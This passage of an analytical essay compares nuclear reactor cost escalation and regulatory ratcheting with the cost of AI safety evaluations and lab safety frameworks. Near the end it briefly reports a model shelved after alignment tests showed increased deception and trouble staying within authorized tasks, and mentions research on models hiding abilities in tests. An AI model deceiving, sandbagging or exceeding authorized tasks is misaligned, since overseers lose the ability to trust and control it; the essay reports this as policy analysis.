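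Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tried to measure the effect of repetition by regressing the cost of each pair of reactors on its size, construction time and safety record, and on the number of reactors EDF had already completed. Later French reactors were bigger, took longer to build and had more experience behind them, so the effects were hard to separate, and an ordinary regression found no significant effect of any of these variables. They then used a method that first merges overlapping variables into a few combined ones. It estimated that each earlier reactor of any kind was associated with a 1.2% higher cost, each earlier one of the same size class with a 0.5% lower cost, and each earlier one of the same type with a further 0.6% reduction.

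One more reactor of the same type adds to all three counts, so the net effect is close to zero. Repeating a design seems to have held French costs steady, while changing it raised them. Steady costs are a benefit, though a smaller one than the falling costs Wright found for airframes. The published version, *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2015), fits this reading because it credits the building of similar reactors with preventing a severe escalation.

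Researchers disagree about why France's later reactor types mostly cost more than its earlier ones. Grubler blames redesigns made for commercial and political reasons. EDF wanted larger reactors, equipment makers wanted more French components, and the atomic energy agency wanted its own design to replace the American one. This led to the N4, which had serious problems with its digital controls and a leak in 1998 caused by a faulty pipe layout. Grubler accepts that the redesigns made reactors safer but thinks safety explains little of the cost. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque think it explains more, because the reactors with fewer automatic shutdowns and less unplanned loss of output had cost more to build. This correlation doesn't show why engineers changed the designs, and newer reactors might run better for other reasons, but it does suggest that some of the money France spent improved safety.

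The timing of orders also affected costs. EDF had ordered more reactors than the country needed, and after 1981 it stretched out the remaining projects to keep workers and suppliers employed. This probably made the later types slower and more expensive to build. After work on the N4 reactors ended, eight years passed before EDF started the next reactor, Flamanville 3, which was also a new and larger design. EDF first expected it to cost about €3.3 billion in 2010 money. The total reached €23 billion in 2023 money, according to Institut Avant-garde's *Relancer le nucléaire* (2025). The loss of experience coincided with the change in design, so nobody can say how much of the overrun each one caused.

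### Seven countries and a dispute over the data

Earlier studies of France and the United States covered only 26% of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiled overnight costs for 349 reactors, adding data from Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. The steep rise in American costs was an outlier. Costs rose much more gently in many countries, and fell in some places and periods. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

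In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) rejected the analysis by Lovering and colleagues, objecting that it used overnight costs, which exclude interest, chose data selectively, and ignored problems with the French figures. They also thought it misleading to include early experimental and demonstration reactors, which tend to be small and expensive. A cost curve that starts with these reactors will slope down even if commercial builders learned nothing.

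The objection about interest matters a great deal for the American record. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites federal figures showing that interest rose from about 35% of total cost for plants begun in the mid-1960s to about 65% for those begun a decade later. Even if overnight cost, which excludes interest, had stayed at 100, the total would have risen from 154 to 286. Because interest depends on interest rates as well as the length of the project, overnight cost is the better measure of whether builders learned to build, though total cost is more useful to a utility deciding whether to order a reactor. An AI developer needs both kinds of figure, because a test that takes fewer staff hours than before can still cost more if it delays a release for longer.

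Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, also studied seven countries with 58% of the world's reactors, and found that costs fell rapidly with experience until the late 1960s or the 1970s, then rose rapidly. This reversal would be hard to explain if rising costs were inherent to the technology. Unfortunately, the period of falling costs includes the early reactors that Koomey and colleagues distrust as evidence.

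Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that their critics had confused learning curves with experience curves, and cost trends with cost overruns. The second distinction is useful because a reactor can cost twice its estimate and still be cheaper than the one before it. The dispute leaves intact the fairly modest claim that cost trends differed a lot between countries, which counts against a single law for nuclear power costs. But a falling trend in one country is not yet evidence that its builders learned.

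### Standard reactors without standard work

American nuclear costs rose so steeply that the increase hid any learning. For 107 plants, Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated a learning rate of −115%, meaning that costs rose to 2.15 times their previous level with each doubling of the country's total capacity. The lowest rate in the survey of industries that Lapré cites was −8%.

Engineers had long assumed that the average cost across all plants hid savings within particular designs. According to one international guideline, costs should fall by 6% per doubling once builders have installed 8 gigawatts of a design. Costs rose for all four American designs that passed that mark. The first plant was the cheapest in three of them and among the cheapest in the fourth.

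A "standard design" in this record means the same model of reactor. The rest of the plant could differ from site to site, and Eash-Gates and colleagues caution that these differences may explain part of the rise in costs. Their breakdown of 61 items in the budget of a plant with one Westinghouse reactor model between 1976 and 1987 supports that caution. The work of designing, checking and managing the plant kept growing even though the reactor model stayed the same. Indirect costs, mainly head-office engineering and purchasing, site supervisors, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes, accounted for 72% of the increase. Materials, equipment and installation labor accounted for the rest.

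Why it grew is less certain. In 1988 the federal cost database listed several reasons, including multiplying safety rules, repeated design changes in response to them, rework, analyses that required extreme precision, managers' preoccupation with inspectors, and low worker morale. It didn't show how much each contributed, and most of them probably reinforced each other.

Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how much different causes contributed to the rising cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Its design did not change until 1987, yet by then the amount of steel that crews installed per hour had fallen by 40% and the amount of concrete by 50%. In a survey from that period, craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because materials or tools were missing, work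 areas were overcrowded or crews got in each other's way. After 1987 Westinghouse adopted a new design that can cool the reactor in an emergency with less operator action, but it needed a free-standing steel vessel five times as thick. About 80% of the total cost increase came after 1987.

Over both periods, the researchers attribute about 30% of the rise to research and development, chiefly the new design, and about 70% to what happened on site. Of those 70 percentage points, they attribute about 30 to direct interference from safety inspection and quality control. They call most of the rest "worsening despite doing," meaning problems, such as a poor supply of tools, that practice did not fix. These shares depend on the researchers' judgment about what caused each change. The direct cost of the building is also only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant. The 30 points for inspection and quality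 control are better treated as a minimum for safety's share of the rise, because safety was also one of the reasons for the new design.

A safety test for AI models can have the same cost structure. Suppose a test costs 100, with 30 for software and computing and 70 for the staff who adapt it to a new model, supervise the runs, write up the results and answer reviewers. If several labs halve the software and computing cost by sharing the software, but review requirements increase the staff work by 30%, the total will rise to 106, even though a lab that recorded only software and computing would report a 50% saving.

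Growing requirements don't fully explain American costs, which also varied widely between plants finished at the same time. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two benchmarks from the federal database for the same size of reactor entering service in 1987. The benchmark for median American experience is $2.529 billion and 98 months, while the one based on a small group of plants with better experience is $1.456 billion and 72 months. The median cost is 74% higher, although both benchmarks describe plants under the same national regulator. The compilers took the small group from the cheap end of the range, so its lower cost partly reflects luck and easier sites.

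Forsyth and colleagues' model attributes 48% of the difference, including added interest, to rework and 30% to low productivity on site. The exact shares depend on assumptions, such as a productivity figure taken from a recent project in Georgia. But a large part of the median plant's cost was evidently avoidable without asking the regulator for anything.

### Whose experience lowered costs

If only some kinds of construction experience save money, combining all kinds into one total will hide the saving. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel tested for this with 128 observations from the United States and France, counting each pair of French reactors as one observation. For each project, they counted earlier reactors in four groups, by whether the same firm had managed construction and whether the reactor was the same model.

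Their statistical model has one equation for construction time and another that explains overnight cost partly by construction time. It needs both because time and cost affect each other. Delays add to costs because idle crews and equipment must still be paid for, but a utility can also spend more to finish sooner. To isolate the effect of time on cost, the economists use growth in electricity demand. A utility that expects fast growth wants its reactor sooner, and they assume that expected demand doesn't otherwise affect construction costs. That assumption is open to question because a boom in demand can also raise the price of skilled labor and parts. To guard against this, they include wages, cement prices and the number of reactors under construction.

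The table shows their main estimates as changes per doubling of each kind of experience. The cost column combines the direct effect of experience with its effect through construction time.

| Earlier reactors | Construction time | Overnight cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same builder, same model | +1% | −8% |
| Same builder, other models | +2% | +5% |
| Other builders, same model | +1% | +5% |
| Other builders, other models | +10% | +15% |

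Costs fell only with the same builder's experience of the same reactor model, and this is the only direct effect of experience on cost that is statistically significant. Experience of other reactor models, at the same firm or elsewhere, was associated with longer construction times, and these associations are also significant. It seems unlikely that this experience itself slowed construction. The number of other reactors grew year by year along with safety rules and complexity, so it may reflect some of their effect, even though the statistical model controls for a general time trend.

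The 8% saving is lower than the figure in the paper, where the economists conclude that the second unit costs 12.4% less than the first. They get 12.4% by multiplying their elasticity, −0.124, by 100. The elasticity means that 1% more experience goes with a 0.124% lower cost, but it applies to small changes, and over a doubling the savings shrink as experience accumulates. Since −0.124 is the exponent −*b* in Wright's formula, a doubling multiplies cost by 2^(−0.124), or 0.918, a saving of about 8%. A saving of 12.4% would take nearly a tripling of experience. These figures come from the 2013 working paper, which preceded the 2015 journal article.

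If each doubling of experience cuts the cost of the same work by 8%, a reactor still becomes more expensive when the required work grows by more than 9% over that doubling.

Other builders' experience with the same model seemed to lower costs little, if at all, which suggests that a common design does not spread learning by itself. In the notation of the pooling example, the spillover θ was close to zero. The estimate is imprecise, but its margin of error allows a direct saving of only about 2% per doubling. It comes entirely from American firms, since EDF managed every French project. The American firms were separate companies and often worked under contracts that reimbursed whatever they spent, so they had little reason to teach each other or to economize.

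Even when a builder learned from its own projects, the savings did not always reach the customer. An older federal study that Forsyth and colleagues cite found significant learning among construction managers only where the utility managed construction itself. Those projects also cost 35% less. Outside firms may have learned just as much and kept the savings as profit.

Standardization also had the more immediate benefit of making construction faster and cheaper. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel measured standardization with an index that equals 1 when a country is building a single model and approaches 0 as it builds many different ones. The average was 0.15 for American reactors and 0.47 for French ones. By their estimate, moving from the American average to the French one shortens construction by about 17%. The shorter construction in turn lowers cost by 30% in their main model, or by about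 18% in a version that also includes patents. They suggest this happens because the regulator has fewer designs to assess and suppliers can make the same parts in series.

Data from six countries support the view that variety lengthened construction times, but variety was not decisive. Britain had the least variety of the six, with an average index of 0.86, and took 8.6 years per reactor. Japan had more variety than France but took 4.1 years.

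New technology raised costs in this model. A 10% larger stock of national nuclear patents was associated with costs about 14% higher, whereas research lowers costs in most energy technologies. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's explanation is that nuclear research served mainly to satisfy safety regulators, and that it did make existing reactors safer. National patent counts don't show which inventions were used in which reactor, so the size of the effect is doubtful. But the direction is plausible, and it means that part of the cost increase that looks like negative learning came from making reactors safer.

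By these estimates, France's cost advantage came mostly from avoiding whatever went wrong in America, and only a little from repeating designs. An average French reactor followed about nine earlier ones of the same model by the same builder, compared with two for an average American reactor. At an elasticity of −0.124, that difference would lower cost by roughly 15%. The actual gap was far larger. In the same data, Chooz cost 2,200 euros per kilowatt, while the Shoreham plant in New York, finished in 1989, cost 8,500.

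### South Korea and China

South Korea has the best record in the seven-country data, with costs that fell continuously. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, which employed two of the study's three authors, stresses that the country started unusually, by importing large, proven foreign reactors, skipping the demonstration stage, and developing its own design only later. One company, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, designs, builds, owns and operates all of the country's plants. This looks like the French system, but with a later and more cautious move to a national design.

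The Korean figures are hard to check because, as Eash-Gates and colleagues note, independently verified cost data are largely missing for South Korea, Japan and China. Construction times are public, however, and show no sign of the delays seen in the United States. Korean reactors took 4.9 years to build on average, about half as long as American ones.

China is a newer and larger test, with 58 reactors operating in 2024. In a 2025 *Nature* comment, *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues report that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly stable since. They credit stable regulation, cheap state finance, good management and, above all, the replacement of imported parts with Chinese ones. Some Chinese-made components, such as tubes and charging pumps, cost half as much as imports.

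These data also have weaknesses. Liu explained in a talk about the project, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, that the costs came from news stories, industry reports, statistical yearbooks and environmental assessments because no audited figures exist. Most sources give a plant's total investment, from which Liu subtracted interest at an assumed rate of 3.5%, based on what the state-owned companies usually pay.

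Liu doubts that learning contributed much to the fall in costs. The share of Chinese content in a plant predicted its cost well. Of the two main domestic designs, one had no statistically significant learning rate. The other became cheaper, but over the same years its builders were buying more parts in China and putting more units on each site. When a plant had two units, the second was built no faster than the first.

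Firms that built the structures of nuclear plants became faster with experience, but those that installed the equipment became slower, probably because the equipment changed from one model to the next and grew more complicated. A safety team may likewise get faster at the fixed parts of a test and slower at adapting it to each new AI model.

The shape of the Chinese cost curve also fits the supply explanation. Switching from imported to domestic parts saves money once, and a country that already makes nearly everything itself has little left to switch. If experience had driven the savings, costs should have kept falling as the fleet grew. Learning may still have contributed, however. The share of domestic content rose over the same years as experience did, and Chinese suppliers must have learned to make the parts. China also adopted reactors with more safety features after the Fukushima accident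 in 2011. If each new reactor required more work while its cost stayed level, the cost of a given amount of work may have been falling.

Liu reports that China has built one of its newer reactor models in Pakistan at about twice the domestic cost. One foreign customer is a small sample, but the difference suggests that the design itself contributed little to the low cost of reactors in China.

### What separated the cheaper programs from the dearer ones

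Countries where costs rose less or fell mostly gave the work to an organization that would also work on the next reactor. EDF and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power managed their own projects, and China's state companies work under central coordination. In the United States, dozens of utilities hired various firms to adapt the same few reactor designs to different sites. Firms gained nothing measurable from other firms' experience with the same model, which suggests that most of the useful knowledge stayed with the people and procedures of the firm that had built it.

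France kept the same builder, but its costs still rose when EDF changed the design, and they rose most when another new design followed a long pause. Keeping the same builder seems to have helped only when the design stayed the same and orders continued.

The timing of design changes may matter as much as their number. EDF put most of its changes into the next series of reactors, so crews could finish the plants they had started. American designers revised plants that were already half built, and rework is the largest item in the cost overrun that Forsyth and colleagues model. Two countries could therefore add the same safety requirements over a decade at very different costs.

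AI developers that adopt a common evaluation protocol but each run it with their own staff would be closer to the American utilities than to EDF. To gain more than cheaper software, they would need to share staff too, for example by having one outside team run the same test on all their models. Boiteux's rule about changes is easier to copy. A lab could freeze a test while it evaluates a release and save improvements for the next version. The rule was mainly a defense against clever ideas, though, and a lab that applied it to a newly discovered danger would release the current model without checking for that danger.

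## How safety requirements accumulate

EDF could save its improvements for the next series of reactors because it controlled the design. American utilities had less control because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and from 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could add a safety requirement even when a plant was half built or already running.

Critics call the buildup of safety requirements regulatory ratcheting, after the wrench that tightens a bolt and never loosens it. An accident or a new finding can lead to a new requirement. If the requirement covers work already under way, crews have to redo some of that work and the project falls behind. Nobody has the job of removing the requirement if it turns out to be unnecessary.

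### New rules for half-built plants

In January 1972, after criticism from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) opened hearings on rules for emergency core cooling systems, which keep a reactor's core from melting in an accident. The hearings lasted eighteen months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony (Benson 2022, *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*). The AEC then applied its new criteria even to reactors that already had licenses, which was rare for a major rule.

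Bernard Cohen's *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) describes how such changes disrupted construction. Sometimes a new rule required more equipment in a room whose walls were already standing, so crews moved pipes and cables they had just installed, or chipped out concrete. A supervisor who found two pipes in each other's way could once have moved one a few inches, but under the new rules the home office first had to recheck the plant's resistance to vibration and earthquakes while welders waited. Some builders also added features in anticipation of rules that were never issued.

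Bernard Cohen calls these mid-construction changes "regulatory turbulence" and thinks they did more damage than the same rules would have done to a plant still being designed. The labor figures are consistent with this. In 1987, field supervision cost $320 per kilowatt at a plant with median experience and $65 at the best plants, almost a fivefold difference. Structural labor cost only 1.6 times as much at the median plant as at the best ones. Changes to a half-built plant would probably add the most work for supervisors and engineers, but bad management would have the same effect.

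Bernard Cohen overstates slightly when he says that the NRC only ever tightened its rules, even when experience showed that early ones had been too strict. Benson counted the regulatory guides for plant design and construction, which are the staff's non-binding advice on how to satisfy the rules. The AEC issued 36 new guides in 1973 and the NRC revised 30 in 1978, but the NRC also withdrew substantial numbers in 1981, 1991 and 2010. These counts measure the burden only roughly, because many of the new guides may have explained existing rules, and the NRC withdrew some guides only because their content had moved into regulations or industry codes.

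Officials have reason to prefer adding rules to removing them, because an official who removes one risks the blame for the next accident and gets little credit for the money that utilities save.

### How much of the cost came from regulation

Bernard Cohen estimates that ratcheting quadrupled the cost of an American nuclear plant, "quite aside from the effects of inflation." He says the inflation-adjusted cost of labor and materials roughly doubled between 1971 and 1980. Over the same years, the time needed to build a plant rose from 7 years to 12, which he says doubled the final cost again.

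The second doubling does depend on inflation. It comes from a multiplier that covers price increases and interest during construction. The multiplier was 1.45 for a plant begun in 1973, when builders expected construction to take 8 years and inflation was 4%. By 1980 it was 3.2, with 12 years of construction and 12% inflation. At the 1973 yearly rate, four more years of construction would have raised the multiplier only to about 1.75, adding about 20% to the total cost. Most of the remaining increase came from inflation and high interest rates.

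The first doubling is better evidence. One study that Bernard Cohen cites found that between the early and late 1970s, new requirements increased the steel in a plant of the same output by 41%, the concrete by 27%, the piping by 50% and the electrical cable by 36%. These increases are clearly growth in scope, but they are too small to double the cost of a plant, so much of the doubling must have come from labor. The best projects avoided a large part of that added labor cost.

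Ted Nordhaus also blames regulation, but in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, he describes two sudden increases in cost instead of a ratchet. One followed the *Calvert Cliffs* ruling of 1971, in which a federal court required the AEC to prepare its own environmental impact statements. Reactors completed under the revised rules took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more. The other followed the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Reactors under construction at the time and finished later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before the accident.

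Bernard Cohen, by contrast, says the improvements prompted by Three Mile Island added only a few percent. Both could be right, since the larger figure includes everything that went wrong at those plants. It also reflects selection, because the slowest and most troubled projects of the 1970s were the most likely to be unfinished in March 1979, so they would have raised the later median even without new rules. Nordhaus accepts that a lack of standardization, expensive labor and materials, and utilities that could pass their costs to customers all contributed.

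In other studies, regulation plays a smaller or more indirect part. A congressional study from the mid-1980s, quoted in the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992), listed growing regulatory requirements as a financial risk alongside uncertain demand for electricity, operating problems and public opposition. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety inspection and quality control directly caused only a minority of the increase in the containment building's cost.

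In *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), Linda Cohen studied 116 reactors whose owners applied for permits between 1966 and 1974. Members of the public could contest a license in hearings, and utilities complained that this caused needless delay. Some contested cases did take much longer, which raised the cost of a plant by as much as 10%. Yet the objectors almost never forced a major design change. The longest delays came when they challenged the AEC's rules on severe accidents, which the licensing boards had no power to change. Cohen traced the problem to the regulator's failure to decide how much risk was acceptable.

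This is the worst kind of cost for this comparison, because the money paid for hearing time and no extra equipment. A safety review at an AI lab can have the same problem if the reviewers have no agreed threshold, because they can keep asking for another test however good the results are.

Regulation was probably a large cause of rising American costs, especially when it required changes to plants already under construction, but the evidence does not support a factor of four.

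### Whether the scrutiny made plants safer

Benson tested whether rising costs had made reactors safer, using the reports that plants must send the NRC about events such as unplanned shutdowns and failed safety equipment. The data cover 115 reactors from 1984, when reporting rules became uniform, to 2020. Benson measured how long the regulator had taken to review each reactor's operating license application, and compared reactors observed in the same year, adjusting for age, size and the builder's experience.

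A 1% longer review was associated with about 0.4% fewer reported events. Average review time rose from 21 months before *Calvert Cliffs* to 82 months for applications filed after it, a factor of 3.9. Since 3.9^(−0.4) is about 0.58, the longer reviews correspond to about 42% fewer reported events.

Benson does not claim that the reviews caused the improvement. Review time is an odd measure of scrutiny because, as Linda Cohen notes, the regulator timed reviews to end when construction did, so slower builders got longer reviews. But when Benson also adjusted for construction time and overnight cost, the estimate stayed at 0.4, which makes it less likely that slow construction explains the result. The reported events are also mostly minor, so a plant could have fewer of them without having a lower chance of a meltdown.

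By contrast, longer reviews of construction permits, more amendments to the safety documents and more interventions by state governments had no measurable relationship to later events. Benson suggests that the operating license dealt with how each plant would run, while the most important design changes, such as those for emergency cooling, applied to every reactor at once. A comparison between reactors cannot detect the benefit of a change they all made, so the result is weak evidence on whether the expensive design rules of the 1970s were worth their cost.

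Bernard Cohen reports that many people in the nuclear industry thought those rules had not made plants safer, because the extra pipes and wiring created new ways for a plant to fail. AI safeguards can also create new weaknesses. For example, a monitoring system with access to every internal conversation gives attackers another target.

### As low as reasonably achievable

American radiation rules include a duty that seems designed to grow stricter over time. Besides staying below fixed dose limits, anyone licensed to use radioactive material must keep exposures "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking into account cost, technology and the interests of society.

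The usual scientific basis for ALARA is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. Under this model, every reduction in dose has some benefit, however small. The model is hard to check at low doses because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, so a few additional deaths would not be detectable.

Jack Devanney, an engineer, argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* that ALARA prevents nuclear power from ever becoming cheap. If a plant finds a way to save money, it can afford more protection, so more protection becomes reasonable and the saving disappears.

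An example with invented numbers shows that the argument is half right. Suppose avoiding one unit of exposure is worth $1,000. Ten measures would each avoid one unit for $800, and four more would each do so for $1,200. The plant adopts only the first ten and spends $8,000. Experience then cuts all these costs by 20%. The first ten measures now cost $6,400 in total, and the other four cost $960 each, which makes them worth adopting too. With all fourteen in place, the plant spends $10,240, or 28% more than before.

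Falling unit cost has led the plant to expand the scope of its protection, which is worthwhile because the extra protection costs $3,840 and is worth $4,000. Devanney's problem arises only if nobody keeps the value of avoided exposure fixed at $1,000. "Reasonable" can then come to mean whatever the plant can afford, and every saving raises that amount.

The NRC now accepts that this happened to some extent. In a rule it proposed in July 2026, it writes that licensees and inspectors often applied dose reduction "without a reasonable stopping point." It also reports that plants differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and that most spend well above the agency's benchmark. *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar drift from "as low as reasonably achievable" toward "as low as possible." Five years earlier, the NRC had rejected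 petitions to drop ALARA, explaining that it required reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose.

ALARA still looks like a minor cause of high nuclear costs. The NRC expects its proposal to save the whole industry about $9.5 million a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of building one reactor. The estimate leaves out savings the agency could not quantify, which might be larger for new designs. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expects few changes at existing large plants but thinks clearer rules could help companies designing small ones (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*).

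The proposal follows Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order directed the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear model, and to consider "determinate radiation limits." The Department of Energy dropped ALARA from its own rules in January 2026. The NRC would replace ALARA with a graded approach, in which precautions become stricter as expected doses approach the limit. The dose limits for workers and the public would stay the same, but limits on doses from a plant's discharges would rise, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). Existing licensees could keep their current programs.

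Public comment on the rule closed on August 31, according to ASNT's *NRC Moves to Replace ALARA in Radiation Protection Overhaul*, and the NRC had said in July that it expected to finish the rule within months. In October, the NRC completed a different rule, its first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. This one lets applicants for reactor licenses reuse test data from government demonstration projects, as gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*. It is closer to what AI labs hope to get from sharing, since it lowers the cost of producing evidence while the NRC still judges each design independently.

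Opponents of the ALARA proposal point out that the science has not changed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* notes that the NRC itself confirmed the science behind the linear model. The NRC objects mostly to how people applied ALARA, and a stopping rule would address that objection without repealing ALARA.

Joslin and colleagues propose such a rule. A regulator would find all the options whose benefits exceed their costs, then choose the one with the lowest exposure. This is better than an open-ended duty, but it can still require spending more on a reduction than it is worth. Suppose avoiding each unit of exposure is worth $100. One option might avoid one unit for $10, while another might avoid two units for $190. Both pass the test, so the rule picks the second, although avoiding the extra unit costs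 $180 and is worth only $100. The regulator would need to apply the test to each additional reduction in exposure, not only to the whole option.

### Limits on adding requirements

The NRC's backfit rule, which took its present form in 1988, limits the changes the agency can impose on plants it has already approved. The NRC must show that a change would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. It can skip this test when a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public or to make a plant comply with existing rules.

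The backfit rule came too late for most American reactors, which were finished or nearly finished by 1988. It also limits only new requirements and doesn't assign anyone to find old ones to remove. Executive Order 14300 addresses that gap crudely, by ordering a revision of the whole rulebook at once, which can remove useful requirements along with useless ones. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor licensing and oversight rules, as Law360 reported in *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

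Even without such an order, the NRC has sometimes refused to tighten its rules. In 1991 it kept the yearly dose limit for workers at 5 rem, although the International Commission on Radiological Protection had recommended an average of 2. In 2012 the commissioners rejected a staff plan to prepare a lower limit, and in 2016 they abandoned a wider revision of the radiation rules because they judged the existing ones adequate. An agency can therefore resist the tendency to ratchet, at least when it isn't being held responsible for a recent accident.

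British law deliberately gives safety more weight than cost. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a coal mine, employers have had to take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. British safety regulators have no fixed formula, but they mention factors from about 2 to 10 in their guidance, with higher ones for graver risks. With a factor of 3, the plant in the earlier example would pay up to $3,000 to avoid exposure worth $1,000, so it would have adopted all fourteen measures from the beginning.

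A factor above 1 makes sense when analysts are likely to underestimate harm. It raises the cost of safety but still provides a stopping point, as long as the regulator does not raise the factor whenever measures become cheaper.

An exception like the one in the backfit rule would let AI labs follow Boiteux's practice without ignoring a serious new threat. By default, a lab could apply new requirements starting with its next model. It would apply them to the current model only when it judges that releasing the model without them would be unsafe. The lab would have to state its reasons each time, because otherwise it would soon treat every change as urgent.

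### Safety frameworks that grow with the model

AI developers' safety frameworks are designed to require more work as models improve and cross more capability thresholds, even if the frameworks don't change. Developers also revise the frameworks, which can tighten or loosen the requirements.

| Date | Developer | Added | Weakened or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Research on new risks, such as models hiding their abilities in tests | Persuasion as a tracked risk; fixed requirements, which it may now adjust if a rival does less |
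| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Some protection against theft of model weights by employees |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | A threshold for harmful manipulation | |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular public risk reports | The promise to pause if safeguards were not ready |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring of more training runs and tests | |

The changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy do not look like a ratchet. The first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The 2026 version replaced this with a much more conditional promise to delay, which depends partly on whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. This removed the most expensive requirement in the policy, but the new version also added cheaper ones, mainly reports, so the total number of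 requirements grew.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. The companies' models were similar enough that the difference probably came from judgment or priorities rather than risk.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind has similarly written that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them.

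Such clauses are defensible for misuse, but not for models that act against their developers' wishes. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unprotected model, a safeguard on OpenAI's model prevents less harm than before. But a rival's badly behaved agent doesn't make OpenAI's agents any less dangerous, and a second such agent adds to the total risk. A clause based on risk would therefore apply only to misuse. These clauses could also cause a ratchet in reverse, in which each company lowers its requirements a little because another has done so.

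Nuclear utilities all answered to one regulator, so they could not lower their requirements in response to a competitor. AI developers can still change most of their own rules, although laws limit this in some places. For them, the more likely problem may be that competition narrows what the rules cover.

### Delay as a cost

A safety requirement can be easy to check and still be very expensive for a company whose model fails it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported in late September that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra,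 came out in November, the same month OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

OpenAI has not said what the delay cost. Bernard Cohen estimates that delaying a finished nuclear plant costs more than a million dollars a day, mostly because the owner has already spent the money and has nothing to sell. A lab with a trained model is in a similar position, and its product loses value faster because a rival may release a better one within weeks.

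A safety budget can easily omit the cost of delaying or cancelling a release. Running the alignment tests probably cost OpenAI about the same whether GPT-6.1 Astra passed or failed, but failing meant giving up the release. The full expected cost of a test is the cost of running it, plus the chance that the model fails multiplied by the cost of the resulting delay. Sharing test software does not reduce the expected cost of delay, but testing earlier in training might, because a developer could then fix a problem before finishing the model.

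The tests apparently found real faults, so OpenAI gained something from the delay, and the delay does not show that the requirement was useless. OpenAI would have gained nothing from the same delay if the cause had been a false alarm or reviewers who could not agree on a threshold.

### A test for useful growth

Bernard Cohen thought that nuclear regulation in the 1970s had become political because it only tightened rules, whereas new information should sometimes loosen them. That test is reasonable for reactors, whose basic dangers stayed much the same, but it works badly for AI because the abilities of the best models have mostly increased. Even a list of requirements that tracked risk perfectly would therefore mostly grow.

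Comparing different models released at about the same time works better. If a small model with no dangerous abilities needs the same tests and reviews as a lab's most capable one, the amount of work probably depends on when the lab wrote its rules, not on the risk. If the small model needs far fewer, the requirements match the risk at least roughly. Benson similarly compared reactors in the same year to keep general trends from distorting the results. OpenAI's monitoring rule of August 2026 does fairly well by this standard, because it applied only to models above a certain level of ability.

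To judge an individual requirement, a lab can name the failure it is meant to catch, plant that failure in a test model, and run the release process with and without the requirement. If the other checks catch the failure just as often without the requirement, it is redundant. If they catch it less often, the lab can compare the harm the requirement avoids with its full cost, including delay. Planted failures may be easier to find than real ones, so a lab should be slower to drop a requirement on this evidence than to keep one.

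A requirement's record in real releases is much weaker evidence. A check with a 14% chance of finding a serious problem in each release would still have a 5% chance of finding nothing in 20 releases, so finding nothing in 20 releases doesn't show that a check is useless. By the time a lab had enough releases to be sure, the models would have changed so much that the early results no longer applied.

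## Shared evaluation protocols

Models change so quickly that a lab can seldom reuse last year's test results, but it can often reuse the test itself. The tasks, the software that runs them and the scoring rules are files that other labs can copy at almost no cost. The savings depend on how much of an evaluation's cost goes into producing those files.

### What an evaluation costs

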